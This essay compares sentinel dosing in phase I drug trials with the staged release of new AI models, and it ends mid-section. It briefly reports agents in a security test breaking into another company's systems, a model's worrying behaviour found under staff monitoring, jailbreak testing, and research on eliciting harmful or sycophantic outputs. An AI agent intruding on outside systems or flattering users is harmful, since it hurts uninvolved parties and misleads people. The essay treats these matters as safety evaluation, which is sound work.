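# Internal staff, red teams and trusted testers as the sentinel population for new AI models

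## Who goes first in drug trials and in AI releases

New drugs and new AI models both reach a small group of people before they reach the public. A drug company usually gives a new compound first to a few healthy volunteers, who don't have the target disease and mostly take part for pay, under close medical supervision. An AI company gives a new frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, first to its own employees, then to people whose job is to make it fail, and then to selected outsiders. Both fields treat the absence of serious harm among early users as a reason to think that wider release is acceptably safe. This inference is the sentinel argument, named after sentinel dosing, in which doctors give a new drug to one or two people and watch them before dosing anyone else in the group.

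### Phase I trials

A phase I trial is the first stage of testing a drug in humans. Its main purpose is to find which doses are safe; whether the drug works is mostly tested in phases II and III. According to *Trained Immunity*, a 2025 review that covers drug development, phase I trials typically have 20 to 100 participants, most of them healthy.

Investigators start with a low dose. For healthy volunteers, this is normally below the dose at which investigators expect the drug to have its intended effect, which they estimate from animal and laboratory studies. They divide the participants into cohorts, small groups in which everyone on the drug gets the same dose, and raise the dose from one cohort to the next. They test single doses first, then repeated doses over several days.

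The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) gives reasons for and against testing new drugs in healthy people first. Patients may vary more in how their bodies handle a drug, and many take other medicines that could interact with it or make the results harder to interpret. A fever in a healthy person who takes nothing else is easier to attribute to the drug. Healthy volunteers therefore give clearer results, but they differ from the patients who will later take the drug. Patients go first when investigators expect the drug to be too toxic for healthy people, as with many cancer chemotherapies.

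Disasters in phase I trials are rare. RAPS (2016), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that companies had run about 14,700 of these trials in the EU between 2005 and November 2016, with 305,000 subjects. Two severe incidents occurred in that period, and both led to rule changes.

### The TGN1412 trial

The earlier incident took place in London on 13 March 2006. The research company Parexel was testing TGN1412 for its developer, TeGenero. The drug was an antibody that stimulates immune cells called T cells, and no human had taken it before. Eight healthy men took part; six received the drug and two a placebo.

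*Sentinel Dosing* (Bonate, Rogge and colleagues, 2025) reports that the men received their infusions about ten minutes apart. The first infusion of the drug was at 08.00 and the sixth at 09.00, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). Symptoms began one to two hours after dosing, so the last man was already receiving his dose by the time the first could be expected to fall ill. The gaps were for "practical reasons", according to the information sheet for volunteers, and were never meant as a safeguard.

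The men developed severe headaches, fever and back pain. Their blood pressure then fell, and fluid leaked from their blood vessels into the surrounding tissue. By midnight all six needed intensive care. The reaction is usually called a cytokine storm, in which immune cells flood the blood with the proteins they use to signal to one another. The hospital doctors, Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, described it in their clinical report, *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. All six men survived, but two years later they all had trouble with their memory, three had depression, and one had lost parts of his fingers to gangrene.

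Animal tests had not revealed the danger. *Living in LALA land*, a 2024 review of antibody engineering, recounts one explanation, that T cells in the monkeys carried the drug's target differently from human T cells. Before the trial, an immunologist had named this reaction in a letter to the ethics committee but called the risk low. The Royal Statistical Society found that the committee had not questioned a plan to dose eight people within two hours, and that the medical assessor at the British regulator had not questioned the intervals between doses either.

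An official inquiry led by Sir Gordon Duff recommended more cautious starting doses and a proper interval between dosing one volunteer and the next. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency included the interval in its first guideline on such trials, advising that one person in each cohort should receive the drug first while the others wait.

Sentinel dosing limits how many people a bad dose can hurt, but it doesn't protect the first person to take it. It would have spared five of the six men who were given TGN1412, though Bonate and colleagues point out that the sixth would have fallen just as ill.

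### Sentinel dosing under the present rules

In January 2016, one volunteer died and five others went to hospital in a trial of BIA 10-2474, an experimental painkiller, in Rennes, France. The agency revised its guideline in 2017, after this second incident, and the revised text uses the term "sentinel dosing".

One person in the cohort receives a single dose of the drug. If the trial includes a placebo, a second person may receive that at the same time. The investigators then wait, typically for at least a day. The length of the wait depends on how long the drug and its effects last in the body and on how uncertain the investigators are about the drug. In *TRUE-1*, a trial of the snakebite drug unithiol in healthy Kenyan adults, investigators planned to dose one sentinel 24 hours before seven others in one cohort and 72 hours before in the next. *A COVID-19 peptide vaccine for the induction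 of SARS-CoV-2 T cell immunity* describes a trial in Tübingen in which researchers watched the first participant for 28 days.

After the waiting period, the investigators review all the data on the sentinels against stopping rules set in advance. In trials with healthy volunteers, dosing stops after one "serious" reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two "severe" but not serious reactions in the same cohort. ("Severe" refers to a reaction's intensity, while "serious" refers to its consequences, such as a danger to life or a hospital stay.) If no rule applies, the rest of the cohort receives the dose. The next cohort must wait until the investigators have reviewed the previous cohort's results. They may lengthen that review if the protocol allows it, but they need a formal amendment to shorten it.

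The European Medicines Agency expects this approach in every cohort, whether the participants take one dose or several. It accepts departures on "a risk-proportionate basis" if the investigators give a clear scientific reason. A German consensus paper of 2026, *Designing integrated early-phase protocols to reduce substantial modifications*, also treats sentinels as the default, so trial designers must justify doing without them.

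Some pharmacologists want to reverse that default. Bonate and colleagues, writing for the policy committee of the American College of Clinical Pharmacology, argue that sentinels take time and money and that many drugs do not warrant them, such as a prodrug that the body converts into an already approved drug. They would keep sentinels for riskier cases, such as drugs that have a new mechanism, bind irreversibly to their target, have effects that rise steeply with the dose, or are poorly predicted by animal tests. They also write that the European guideline leaves no choice about whether to use sentinels. That overstates the requirement, given the clause on departures. The disagreement is about whether trial sponsors should have to justify using sentinels or justify omitting them. The industry federation EFPIA was already asking for sentinel dosing and other precautions to depend on risk when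 the agency consulted on the 2017 revision.

*Sentinel dosing* (Heuberger, Jongh and colleagues, 2025), in the *British Journal of Clinical Pharmacology*, offers a more practical version. Senior staff of the largest Dutch contract research organisations drew up a decision tree that uses the trial's design, the nature of the drug and the results of earlier studies to decide which cohorts need sentinels. Three Dutch phase I units have used it since 2024. In a reply, *Letter to the editor of the Brit J Clin Pharmacol*, Hinder and Sinha (2025) asked for two additions, one based on each disaster. The first is that a drug that activates its target, as TGN1412 did, has a less predictable maximum effect than one that blocks it. The second is that some drugs break down in the body into substances that build up to harmful levels only over repeated doses, which is one of the explanations researchers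 have discussed for BIA 10-2474.

The second point concerns a real weakness of the method. In Rennes, the harm appeared on the fifth and sixth days of repeated dosing and did not affect everyone equally, so it is unclear whether a sentinel would have helped.

The other weakness of sentinel dosing is the small number of sentinels. If a drug seriously harms a fraction *p* of the people who take it, the chance that at least one of *n* sentinels shows the harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. TGN1412 harmed everyone who received it, so a single sentinel would certainly have revealed the problem. If a drug harms one person in ten, a single sentinel reveals it one time in ten, and even six people on the drug reveal it only about half the time (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47). Most sentinels are not seriously harmed, whatever the drug. Bonate and colleagues cite a study of 11,028 healthy participants in which 34 had a serious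 adverse event, 11 of them because of the drug. They warn of a "false sense of security", and the arithmetic supports this warning. Sentinel dosing detects harm well only when the harm is fast and nearly universal.

### How a new AI model reaches the public

AI developers have their own order, based more on custom than on any rulebook like the European one. The stages overlap, and companies change them from model to model.

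The developer's own employees are usually the first to use a new model, often while it is still being trained. This is called internal deployment. Employees use the model for research, programming and office work, so the company gets useful work from it and sees how it behaves on real tasks. The risk is that the model may be able to act on the company's own code and computers.

Red teams try to make a model fail or cause harm, at the developer's request, so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find. They include employees and outside specialists. They spend much of their effort on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

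Trusted testers are people or organisations outside the developer that get the model before the public does, usually by selection and under agreed terms. Only some of them are there to look for harm. They include government institutes that measure dangerous abilities, business customers who try the model on their own work, and security teams who want to fix their software before attackers get the model.

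A developer may then give the new model to a small share of its ordinary users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. These tests show whether people like the model and whether anything breaks under normal use. General release follows. The deployment population is everyone who uses the model from then on, for any purpose.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through most of these stages in the summer of 2026. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company made internal use conditional on an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model stays within the limits people set for it. Once staff had access, automated monitors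 read the model's reasoning and actions on every task.

OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards with internal and external red teams and with automated attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the protections, partly because agents in an earlier OpenAI security test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

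OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, starting with organisations in its Daybreak access programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The head start was meant to let businesses deal with their vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of "alpha testers", with more defenders to join them later. Astra's trusted testers therefore got a more powerful version than the public did, whereas the first volunteers in a drug trial get the lowest dose.

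Anthropic came closer to the medical pattern with Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year. Early signs in training suggested a large jump in ability, and Anthropic explained in the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) that it was worried about damage to the company's own infrastructure. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before opening a model to staff at large. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. Outside testers, including government bodies, also examined it, and in April Anthropic released it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

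Waiting a day and conducting a review before wider exposure is very nearly sentinel dosing, and it had the same problem that the Rennes drug trial had exposed. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour was discovered only later, during monitored use by staff.

In June, Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with added safeguards. By then, staff had used the underlying model extensively, and customers with early access had run their own trials. Outsiders had also spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards for a reward. They found no universal jailbreak, although Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic then extended the model to its subscribers in stages because it was short of computing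 capacity, so a gradual release is not always a safety measure.

The sentinel in a drug trial represents a handful of people who have passed the same medical screening and are waiting for the same dose. The early users of an AI model have to represent everyone who will ever use it, and whether their experience predicts that of later users is an open question.

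## What a first group must be like for its safety to count as evidence

In medicine and public health, "sentinel" can mean the first person to take a new drug, an animal that shows signs of a hazard before people do, or a clinic that watches for a disease for a whole region. The first person dosed is useful because they resemble the people who will take the drug later. The animal is useful because it is easily harmed, and the clinic because its staff observe and report well. Early users of an AI model could be useful in any of these ways, but a group that is good in one way may be poor in the others.

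### People, canaries and clinics

If the first volunteer in a drug trial's cohort (the sentinel) stays well, the others have some reason to expect the same. This evidence is weaker for people who differ more from the sentinel. If investigators foresee that a drug may behave differently in patients than in healthy volunteers, the European Medicines Agency advises them to consider starting again with single, gradually rising doses in the first group of patients.

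Coal miners took canaries and mice underground to warn them of carbon monoxide, as *Sentinel Animals in a One Health Approach* recounts. A canary isn't much like a miner, but the gas affects it sooner, so a healthy canary is better evidence of safe air than a second healthy miner would be. The drawback is false alarms, since air that kills a canary might not have killed a miner.

A sentinel is sensitive only to particular hazards, so a canary that can warn miners of gas can't warn them of a roof collapse. *Pets, Genuine Tools of Environmental Pollutant Detection* requires a sentinel species to be at least as sensitive to poisoning as humans and to live long enough to show chronic as well as acute effects. Red teams are a little like canaries because they put a model under more strain than most users will, but they mainly find the kinds of failure they look for.

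In sentinel disease surveillance, health authorities collect detailed data from a few clinics and hospitals instead of patchy data from all of them. According to the World Health Organization's training manual *How to conduct effective vaccine-preventable diseases case-based surveillance* (2017), these sites should be likely to see cases and should have good laboratories and experienced staff. They are often the largest hospitals in the area.

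Such sites report well, but their patients may not be typical, and even good records omit cases that never reach the clinic. WHO's (2014) standards for influenza surveillance say that sentinel sites should ideally be representative, but the later manual says they rarely are. The manual adds that sentinel sites can miss rare diseases and that their data can't show how common a disease is in the population. The influenza standards also warn that a routine sentinel network is not designed to catch a new strain early. *A Comparative Analysis of Universal and Sentinel Surveillance Data*, a study of COVID-19 in Argentina, Chile and Mexico, suggests that unrepresentative sites may partly explain why sentinel data matched the full data less well for rarer outcomes, such as deaths.

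### The four premises

The sentinel argument needs four premises:

1. Early users resemble later users in the traits that affect harm, or differ from them in known ways.
2. Early users' exposure is at least as great as later users' exposure will be.
3. If harm occurred, it would appear, and someone would notice and report it, before the wider release.
4. Harm stays within the first group.

Epidemiologists have similar criteria for sentinel animals. According to *Dogs (Canis familiaris) as Sentinels for Human Infectious Disease*, an ideal sentinel is susceptible to the infection but survives it, and responds in a way that people can detect and measure. It helps if the animal is more exposed or more susceptible than the human population, because it then gives an earlier warning. The animal should not infect people or help the disease spread.

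The first premise is about susceptibility, which is how likely a given exposure is to harm a person. Early users need to match the public only in traits that affect this likelihood. The words "in known ways" allow for early users who, like canaries, are more susceptible than the public, which makes their safety more reassuring. If early users are less susceptible, and nobody knows by how much, their safety may be very little evidence that the public will be safe.

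Exposure covers how capable the model is, what it is allowed to do, how long people use it and which safeguards are in place. A sentinel in the Rennes trial who had taken only one dose would not have had the repeated exposure that hurt the volunteers there. An AI tester can have more exposure than the public in one respect and less in another. Trusted testers had a stronger version of GPT-6 Astra than the public, but a few weeks with it may not reveal the effects of using the public version for a year.

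The third premise has several parts, and any of them can fail. In the TGN1412 trial the harm was obvious, but it appeared too late. The European Medicines Agency gives a less extreme example, in which investigators raise the dose after reviewing 48 hours of data and a volunteer then has a serious reaction on day seven. The agency therefore advises investigators to review the data from all earlier cohorts again each time they decide on a new dose.

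Even if there is enough time, a finding of "no serious adverse effects" depends on how people looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the investigators studied, and for how long. A clinic that sends no report may have seen no cases or may have forgotten to write, so WHO recommends "zero reporting", in which sites report regularly even when they have found nothing. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about crime. If 99% of a city's people say they have not been burgled, burglary is probably rare there, provided they are telling the truth, but it may not be rare if only 10% have answered.

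The fourth premise usually holds in drug trials, because a side effect stays in the body of the person who took the drug. The premise fails for a sentinel animal that spreads the disease it is supposed to detect. It can also fail for an AI agent, a model that takes actions with tools over many steps. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt a company that had no part in OpenAI's test, so a count of harm among the testers would have missed it. If harm can spread beyond the first group, keeping that group small also does little to limit the damage.

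### Harm rates and subgroups

A population's harm rate depends on who is in it. Suppose that it consists of several subgroups, that each makes up a share *s* of the population, and that a fraction *r* of each comes to harm. The overall rate is the sum of share times rate over all the subgroups:

*R* = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + *s*₃*r*₃ + …

Two populations can have quite different harm rates even if each subgroup has the same harm rate in both. If early users include proportionally fewer people from the highest-risk subgroups, their overall rate will be lower than the public's.

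Statisticians can correct for this by reweighting. They divide each subgroup's share of the target population by its share of the sample, and count each sampled member of that subgroup that many times. If students make up 20% of the public and 10% of the testers, each student counts twice.

*Volunteer Bias in Recruitment, Retention, and Blood Sample Donation* (Jordan, Watkins and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to a Welsh trial of probiotics given to pregnant women and their babies to prevent allergic conditions. About 30% of the 454 women lived in the least deprived fifth of areas, compared with 19% of mothers in the population the trial was meant to represent, so each woman from these areas should count as about 0.64 of a person. The probiotics had reduced eczema only among the least deprived families, so reweighting lowered the estimated reduction in risk from 6.9 to 4.6 percentage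 points, and the data were then consistent with no benefit at all. The trial's other findings did not change.

Reweighting only corrects for traits that someone has measured. It assumes that, within each subgroup, the people in the sample have the same risk as the people outside it. This may be false for volunteers, who often differ from other people in several ways. The women in the Welsh trial, for example, were also more than twice as likely as other women to have asthma.

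The method fails completely when a subgroup is absent from the sample. The subgroup's weight would be its share of the public divided by zero, and the sample would contain no one to apply it to. The subgroup's *r* in the formula is unknown, and the data fit a rate of 0% as well as a rate of 100%. Jordan and colleagues write that when a study leaves out people who are hard to reach, no one can be certain that its findings apply to them. Anyone who wants an estimate has to make an assumption about the missing people or recruit some of them.

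A subgroup with very few testers is nearly as much of a problem as one with none. If 2% of the public but only 0.1% of testers belong to it, reweighting the testers to match the public counts each of those testers 20 times, so a single accident can dominate the result. If none of them is harmed, reweighting makes no difference, because the subgroup's harm count stays at zero.

### The rule of three

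The absence of harm in a group puts an upper limit on the risk but doesn't prove that the risk is zero, even if the group is perfectly representative. The chance that *n* people all escape a harm of probability *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For groups of more than about 30 people, this is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three.

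When no one in a small group is harmed, the upper limit on the rate of harm is still very high. If one sentinel takes a drug and stays well, the limit is 95%. If six people stay well, it is 39%, and if 3,000 do, it is 1 in 1,000.

Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that did not occur in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that they can also apply it to subgroups, such as one age group. *n* is then the number of people in the subgroup, which may be much smaller than the number in the trial. The rule gives an upper limit on the rate, so the true rate may be far lower.

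The rule is less useful for harms that also have other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to study 1,250 emergency patients given a painkiller. If none of them had a liver problem, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems in a group that size even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. Similarly, some users of any popular AI model will have a mental health crisis for unrelated reasons, and only a comparison can show whether the model makes a difference.

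The rule also assumes the cases are independent. Suppose 3,000 testers come from 30 teams of 100, and everyone in a team uses the model for the same work in the same way. In the worst case, either the whole team meets a problem or nobody in it does. The developer then has 30 independent observations instead of 3,000, and the upper limit is about 1 in 10. Real teams are less uniform than that, so the true limit lies somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. One tester asking 3,000 questions also can't replace 3,000 testers.

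### A worked example

Suppose 2% of the public are vulnerable to some harm from a new AI model, each of them has a 1% chance of suffering it, and nobody else is at risk. The overall rate is 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000. If 100 million people use the model, it will harm about 20,000 of them.

Before release, the developer gives the model to 3,000 testers, of whom only three are vulnerable. The chance that all three escape harm is 0.99³, or about 97%. If the 3,000 testers were representative of the public, 60 of them would be vulnerable, but the chance of seeing no case would still be 55%. Other groups do better:

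| Test group | Vulnerable testers | Chance of seeing no case |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 unrepresentative testers | 3 | 97% |
| 3,000 representative testers | 60 | 55% |
| 15,000 representative testers | 300 | 5% |
| 300 vulnerable testers | 300 | 5% |

The absence of harm is evidence of safety only if a harmful model would probably have caused some harm in the test. Suppose that, before testing, the model is equally likely to have this fault or to be harmless. A clean result from the 3,000 unrepresentative testers raises the probability that it is harmless to only 51%. A clean result from the 3,000 representative testers raises it to 65%, and one from the 300 vulnerable testers raises it to 95%.

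The rule of three gives the same upper limit on the harm rate, 1 in 1,000, for both groups of 3,000, but only the representative group justifies it. The other group had just three vulnerable testers, so the exact formula gives a limit of 63% for vulnerable people. Since they make up 2% of the public, the test can't rule out that harm to them alone would raise the public's rate to about 1.3%, more than ten times the rule-of-three limit.

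A representative first group can still miss a problem, and it is not always the best choice. The 3,000 representative testers would miss the problem more often than not, even though they match the public perfectly. The 300 vulnerable testers don't resemble the public, but they are as likely to reveal the problem as a representative group 50 times as large, and they are easier to watch closely. If the developer knows what share of the public is vulnerable, it can use the subgroup formula to convert these testers' harm rate into a rate for the whole public.

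Recruiting vulnerable people on purpose does not raise the expected number of people harmed, even though it may seem wrong. The number is three in either case, because a representative group of 15,000 also contains 300 vulnerable people, whether or not anyone knows who they are. Recruiting them on purpose is difficult because the developer has to know in advance who is vulnerable. A representative sample includes them in the right proportion without anyone having to identify them, so it is the better choice for harms that nobody has thought of.

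### Forecasting rare behaviours from small tests

A developer can ask a model far more questions than it can recruit testers, and some researchers use this to estimate how often rare behaviours will occur after release. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked several small models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each question, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 tries at each question, 74% of the questions had produced at least one harmful answer.

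Small risks add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines how to predict the behaviour of a widely used model from a test in which nothing went wrong.

For each query in a small test set, the researchers measure the probability that the model will show the unwanted behaviour. This is informative even if every answer they see is harmless. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest probabilities in a sample often grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger. If *p* is the probability for a query, −log(−log *p*) for the riskiest queries should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the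 number of queries. The researchers fit this line to the ten riskiest queries in the test set and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk of the riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the results depend on which queries are in the test set. But developers can use this kind of forecast to anticipate a failure before it happens.

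Measuring such small probabilities takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, a form of reweighting. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect its answers, and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly, and about 500 are enough to estimate a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000. The method has the same limit as reweighting people, since the altered model must be able to produce every answer that the original could. It also requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on single questions, not on long conversations or agents.

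These methods help when the first group is small, but not when it is unrepresentative. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. They suggest that developers could draw test queries from past use or a small beta test, but note that attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model. Developers can also replay real conversations through a new model, although those conversations come from users of an older one.

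Even small differences in wording matter. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful question 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from less than one in a million to about one in five. Testers who ask for the same things as the public, but in different words, may therefore get very different answers. The researchers could predict the worst risks among questions they had not measured, but those questions came from the same pool of rephrasings as the measured ones.

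*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows how much estimates of rare behaviour can depend on the choice of prompts. Its method, which needs no access to a model's internal workings, generates random prompts by a fixed rule, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, searches for similar prompts that produce still more extreme ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give excessively long answers. The estimates varied substantially with the rule that generated the prompts, so the researchers present them as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of what will happen after release.

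Forecasts of this kind also estimate how often a model gives certain answers, not how many people those answers hurt. Angell and colleagues estimated how often models give sycophantic answers, which agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. How often such an answer does harm depends on how susceptible the reader is, and more queries to the model cannot measure that.

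## How healthy volunteers differ from patients

Most phase I trials do not meet the first premise of the sentinel argument, that early users resemble later users in the traits that affect harm. Healthy volunteers are usually younger and healthier than the patients who will take the drug. Developers have relied on them for decades, so medicine has a long record of how an unrepresentative first group can mislead and what developers can do about it.

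### Who volunteers are

Fisher, McManus and colleagues (2018), in *Healthy volunteers' perceptions of risk in US Phase I clinical trials*, interviewed 178 people taking part in trials at seven American clinics in 2013. Of the people interviewed, 74% were men and 68% belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. Only 21% were in their first trial. The group reported 1,948 trials in all, and the median volunteer had taken part in five.

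Money explains much of this. Clinics pay volunteers and may keep them on site for weeks, which suits people without regular work. Nearly half of the 178 volunteers had household incomes below $25,000 a year. *Healthy volunteers in US phase I clinical trials* (Kalbaugh, Kalbaugh and colleagues, 2021) followed the same people for three years. At the start, 35% said trials were their full-time job. They completed a median of eight further trials, compared with two for everyone else. By the end, more than a quarter of those still in the study had taken part in over 20 trials.

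The researchers recruited whoever was in the clinics when they visited, so they were more likely to meet frequent volunteers. Their figures describe the people in a trial on a given day better than they describe everyone who has ever volunteered, which makes the figures more useful for judging trial data.

Rein-Hedin, Schultzberg and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Motivations, and Preferences of Healthy Volunteers in Phase I Clinical Trials*, surveyed volunteers in Sweden and found a rather different group:

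| | United States, 2013 (Fisher and colleagues) | Sweden, 2021–24 (Rein-Hedin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of volunteers | 178 | 135 |
| Men | 74% | 56% |
| In their first trial | 21% | 51% |
| Five or more trials | 51% | 13% |
| Unemployed or retired | 41% | 11% |
| University degree | 21% | 42% |

Sweden taxes trial payments, and part-time income reduces unemployment benefit, so unemployed people there have less to gain from volunteering. More than a third of the Swedish volunteers were students. Only 11% were born abroad, compared with 21% of the population, whereas minorities are overrepresented in American trials. Who joins the first group seems to depend on pay, tax and free time, which have little to do with who will take the drug.

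Volunteers in both countries were fairly young, with a median age of 39 in the American study and a mean of 35 in the Swedish one. Some trials recruit an even narrower group. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (Jung, Braun and Wensing, 2020) pooled 12 studies in which Bayer gave people repeated doses of new drugs. Seven of the studies tested drugs for cardiovascular disease, but all 496 participants were men, and their average age was 34.

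Volunteers also choose their trials. *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials* (Fisher, Monahan and Walker, 2019) found that volunteers weigh factors including the likely side effects, the dose, the medical procedures and their trust in the clinic. In the Swedish survey, only 54% were likely to join a trial of a drug that no human had taken before, and only 3% had worried much about side effects in the trial they had just finished. Rein-Hedin and colleagues suspect that more anxious people never volunteer.

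### Volunteers as a model organism

Biologists learn about many species by studying a few "model organisms", such as fruit flies and laboratory mice, which they know well and can easily obtain. In *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework*, Fisher and Walker (2019) argue that healthy volunteers play a similar part in drug research, where the same kind of person stands in for the future patients of almost any drug. Volunteers' blood pressure, blood counts and other measures have to fall within narrow limits. They eat a standard diet and can't leave the clinic. Many come back for other trials because they are paid $100 to $300 a day. This uniformity makes it easier to compare trials but harder to apply their results to ordinary life.

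Fisher and Walker insist that the comparison doesn't lower volunteers' moral standing. Their complaint is that animal researchers have to think about how their results will carry over to humans, while nobody asks the same of researchers who study healthy people. When animal researchers choose a species, they consider three kinds of validity:

- **Face validity:** how well the animal reproduces the disease itself.
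- **Construct validity:** how well it reveals the causes of the disease or the bodily processes behind it.
- **Predictive validity:** how well results in the animal carry over to patients.

We can infer how healthy volunteers would do on each of these tests, though Fisher and Walker don't go through them one by one. Volunteers lack face validity because they don't have the disease. Their construct validity depends on the drug. A healthy liver may break down a drug much as a patient's does, but a drug that acts on a mutated protein in a tumour has nothing to act on in a healthy person. Predictive validity matters most for safety, but a developer can determine it only after patients have taken the drug too, by comparing them with the volunteers.

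Fisher and Walker point out that the same dose can expose women to more of a drug than it does men, and that the drugs withdrawn from the American market for safety reasons had disproportionately harmed women. Older patients may also tolerate a drug less well than volunteers in their thirties. Differences in income or education probably matter much less, since they have little direct effect on how the body handles a drug.

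Fisher and Walker also ask whether regular volunteers tolerate drugs better than other healthy people, since anyone who often felt ill in trials would presumably stop enrolling. They have no measurements of this, but an invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 30% of newcomers are prone to side effects, and half of them return after each trial, compared with 90% of everyone else. By the fifth trial, only about 4% of the remaining volunteers would be prone to side effects.

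Real volunteers probably don't drop out so selectively, since some who leave the pool have found a better way to earn money. In the American study, the share with full-time work rose from 25% to 46% over the three years, and people with full-time jobs at the end had joined fewer new trials than the unemployed.

### The case for healthy volunteers

*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* (Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues, 2018), written by a group that includes drug-company staff, defends the use of healthy volunteers. Its argument is clearest for cancer drugs, which developers have traditionally tested in patients from the start.

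In the usual design for such trials, called 3 + 3, doctors give a low dose to three patients. If none has a reaction bad enough to limit the dose, three new patients receive a higher dose; if one does, three more receive the same dose. Once two patients at the same dose have had such a reaction, the doctors stop raising the dose and go back to a lower one. They pause recruitment while they watch each group.

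Testing a new cancer drug first in patients is slow and hard on them. People with advanced cancer may spend part of the time they have left on a dose too low to help them. When a patient develops a new symptom, doctors may be unable to tell whether the drug or the cancer caused it. Healthy volunteers need no treatment, so they lose nothing medically by taking a low dose. A clinic can also often enrol a group of them on one day.

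These are good reasons to use volunteers to find out how the body absorbs and removes a drug and which doses are plainly too high, but weaker reasons to use them to predict how well patients will tolerate it. Karakunnel and colleagues accept this limit for cancer drugs. Healthy people should take at most one or two doses of these drugs, and doctors often need further studies in patients to judge whether the drugs are safe.

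### When patients' bodies handle a drug differently

The same dose can produce very different amounts of a drug in the blood of a volunteer and of a patient. If people take a drug regularly, its average concentration in the blood settles at about

*C* = *D* / *CL*

where *D* is the amount of the drug that reaches the blood per hour and *CL* is the clearance, the volume of blood that the body rids of the drug per hour. If patients' clearance is half that of volunteers, the same dose gives patients twice the concentration.

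Karakunnel and colleagues cite an analysis of the cancer drug sonidegib in 85 healthy people and 351 cancer patients, in which the healthy people had three times the clearance. By the formula, a patient would have about three times the drug concentration of a healthy person on the same regular dose. A developer who had tested the drug only in healthy people could have greatly underestimated patients' exposure.

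Cabozantinib, another cancer drug, shows the opposite pattern. Patients with medullary thyroid cancer had about 93% higher clearance than healthy volunteers, so their expected concentration was 40% to 50% lower. Patients with other cancers did not show this difference. The approved dose is 140 mg for this thyroid cancer and 60 mg for kidney cancer, a gap that Karakunnel and colleagues attribute to the difference in clearance. A developer who relied on volunteer data would be more likely to underdose these patients than to poison them. Underdosing is still serious for someone with cancer, but a safety trial isn't meant to prevent it.

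Volunteers can also be more sensitive than patients, as canaries were more sensitive than miners. Some modern drugs are proteins, which the immune system may attack. Many cancer patients have weakened immune systems, so testing in healthy people better shows whether a copy of such a drug provokes a greater immune response than the original.

Volunteer data are still useful if someone has measured these differences. Researchers can combine volunteers and patients in one statistical model and estimate how much drug clearance depends on illness, weight, age or genes. Karakunnel and colleagues advise them to assume that cancer patients differ from healthy people until the data show otherwise. The first premise allows for known differences like these, but researchers learned of them only by giving the drugs to patients.

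### When harm needs more doses or more time

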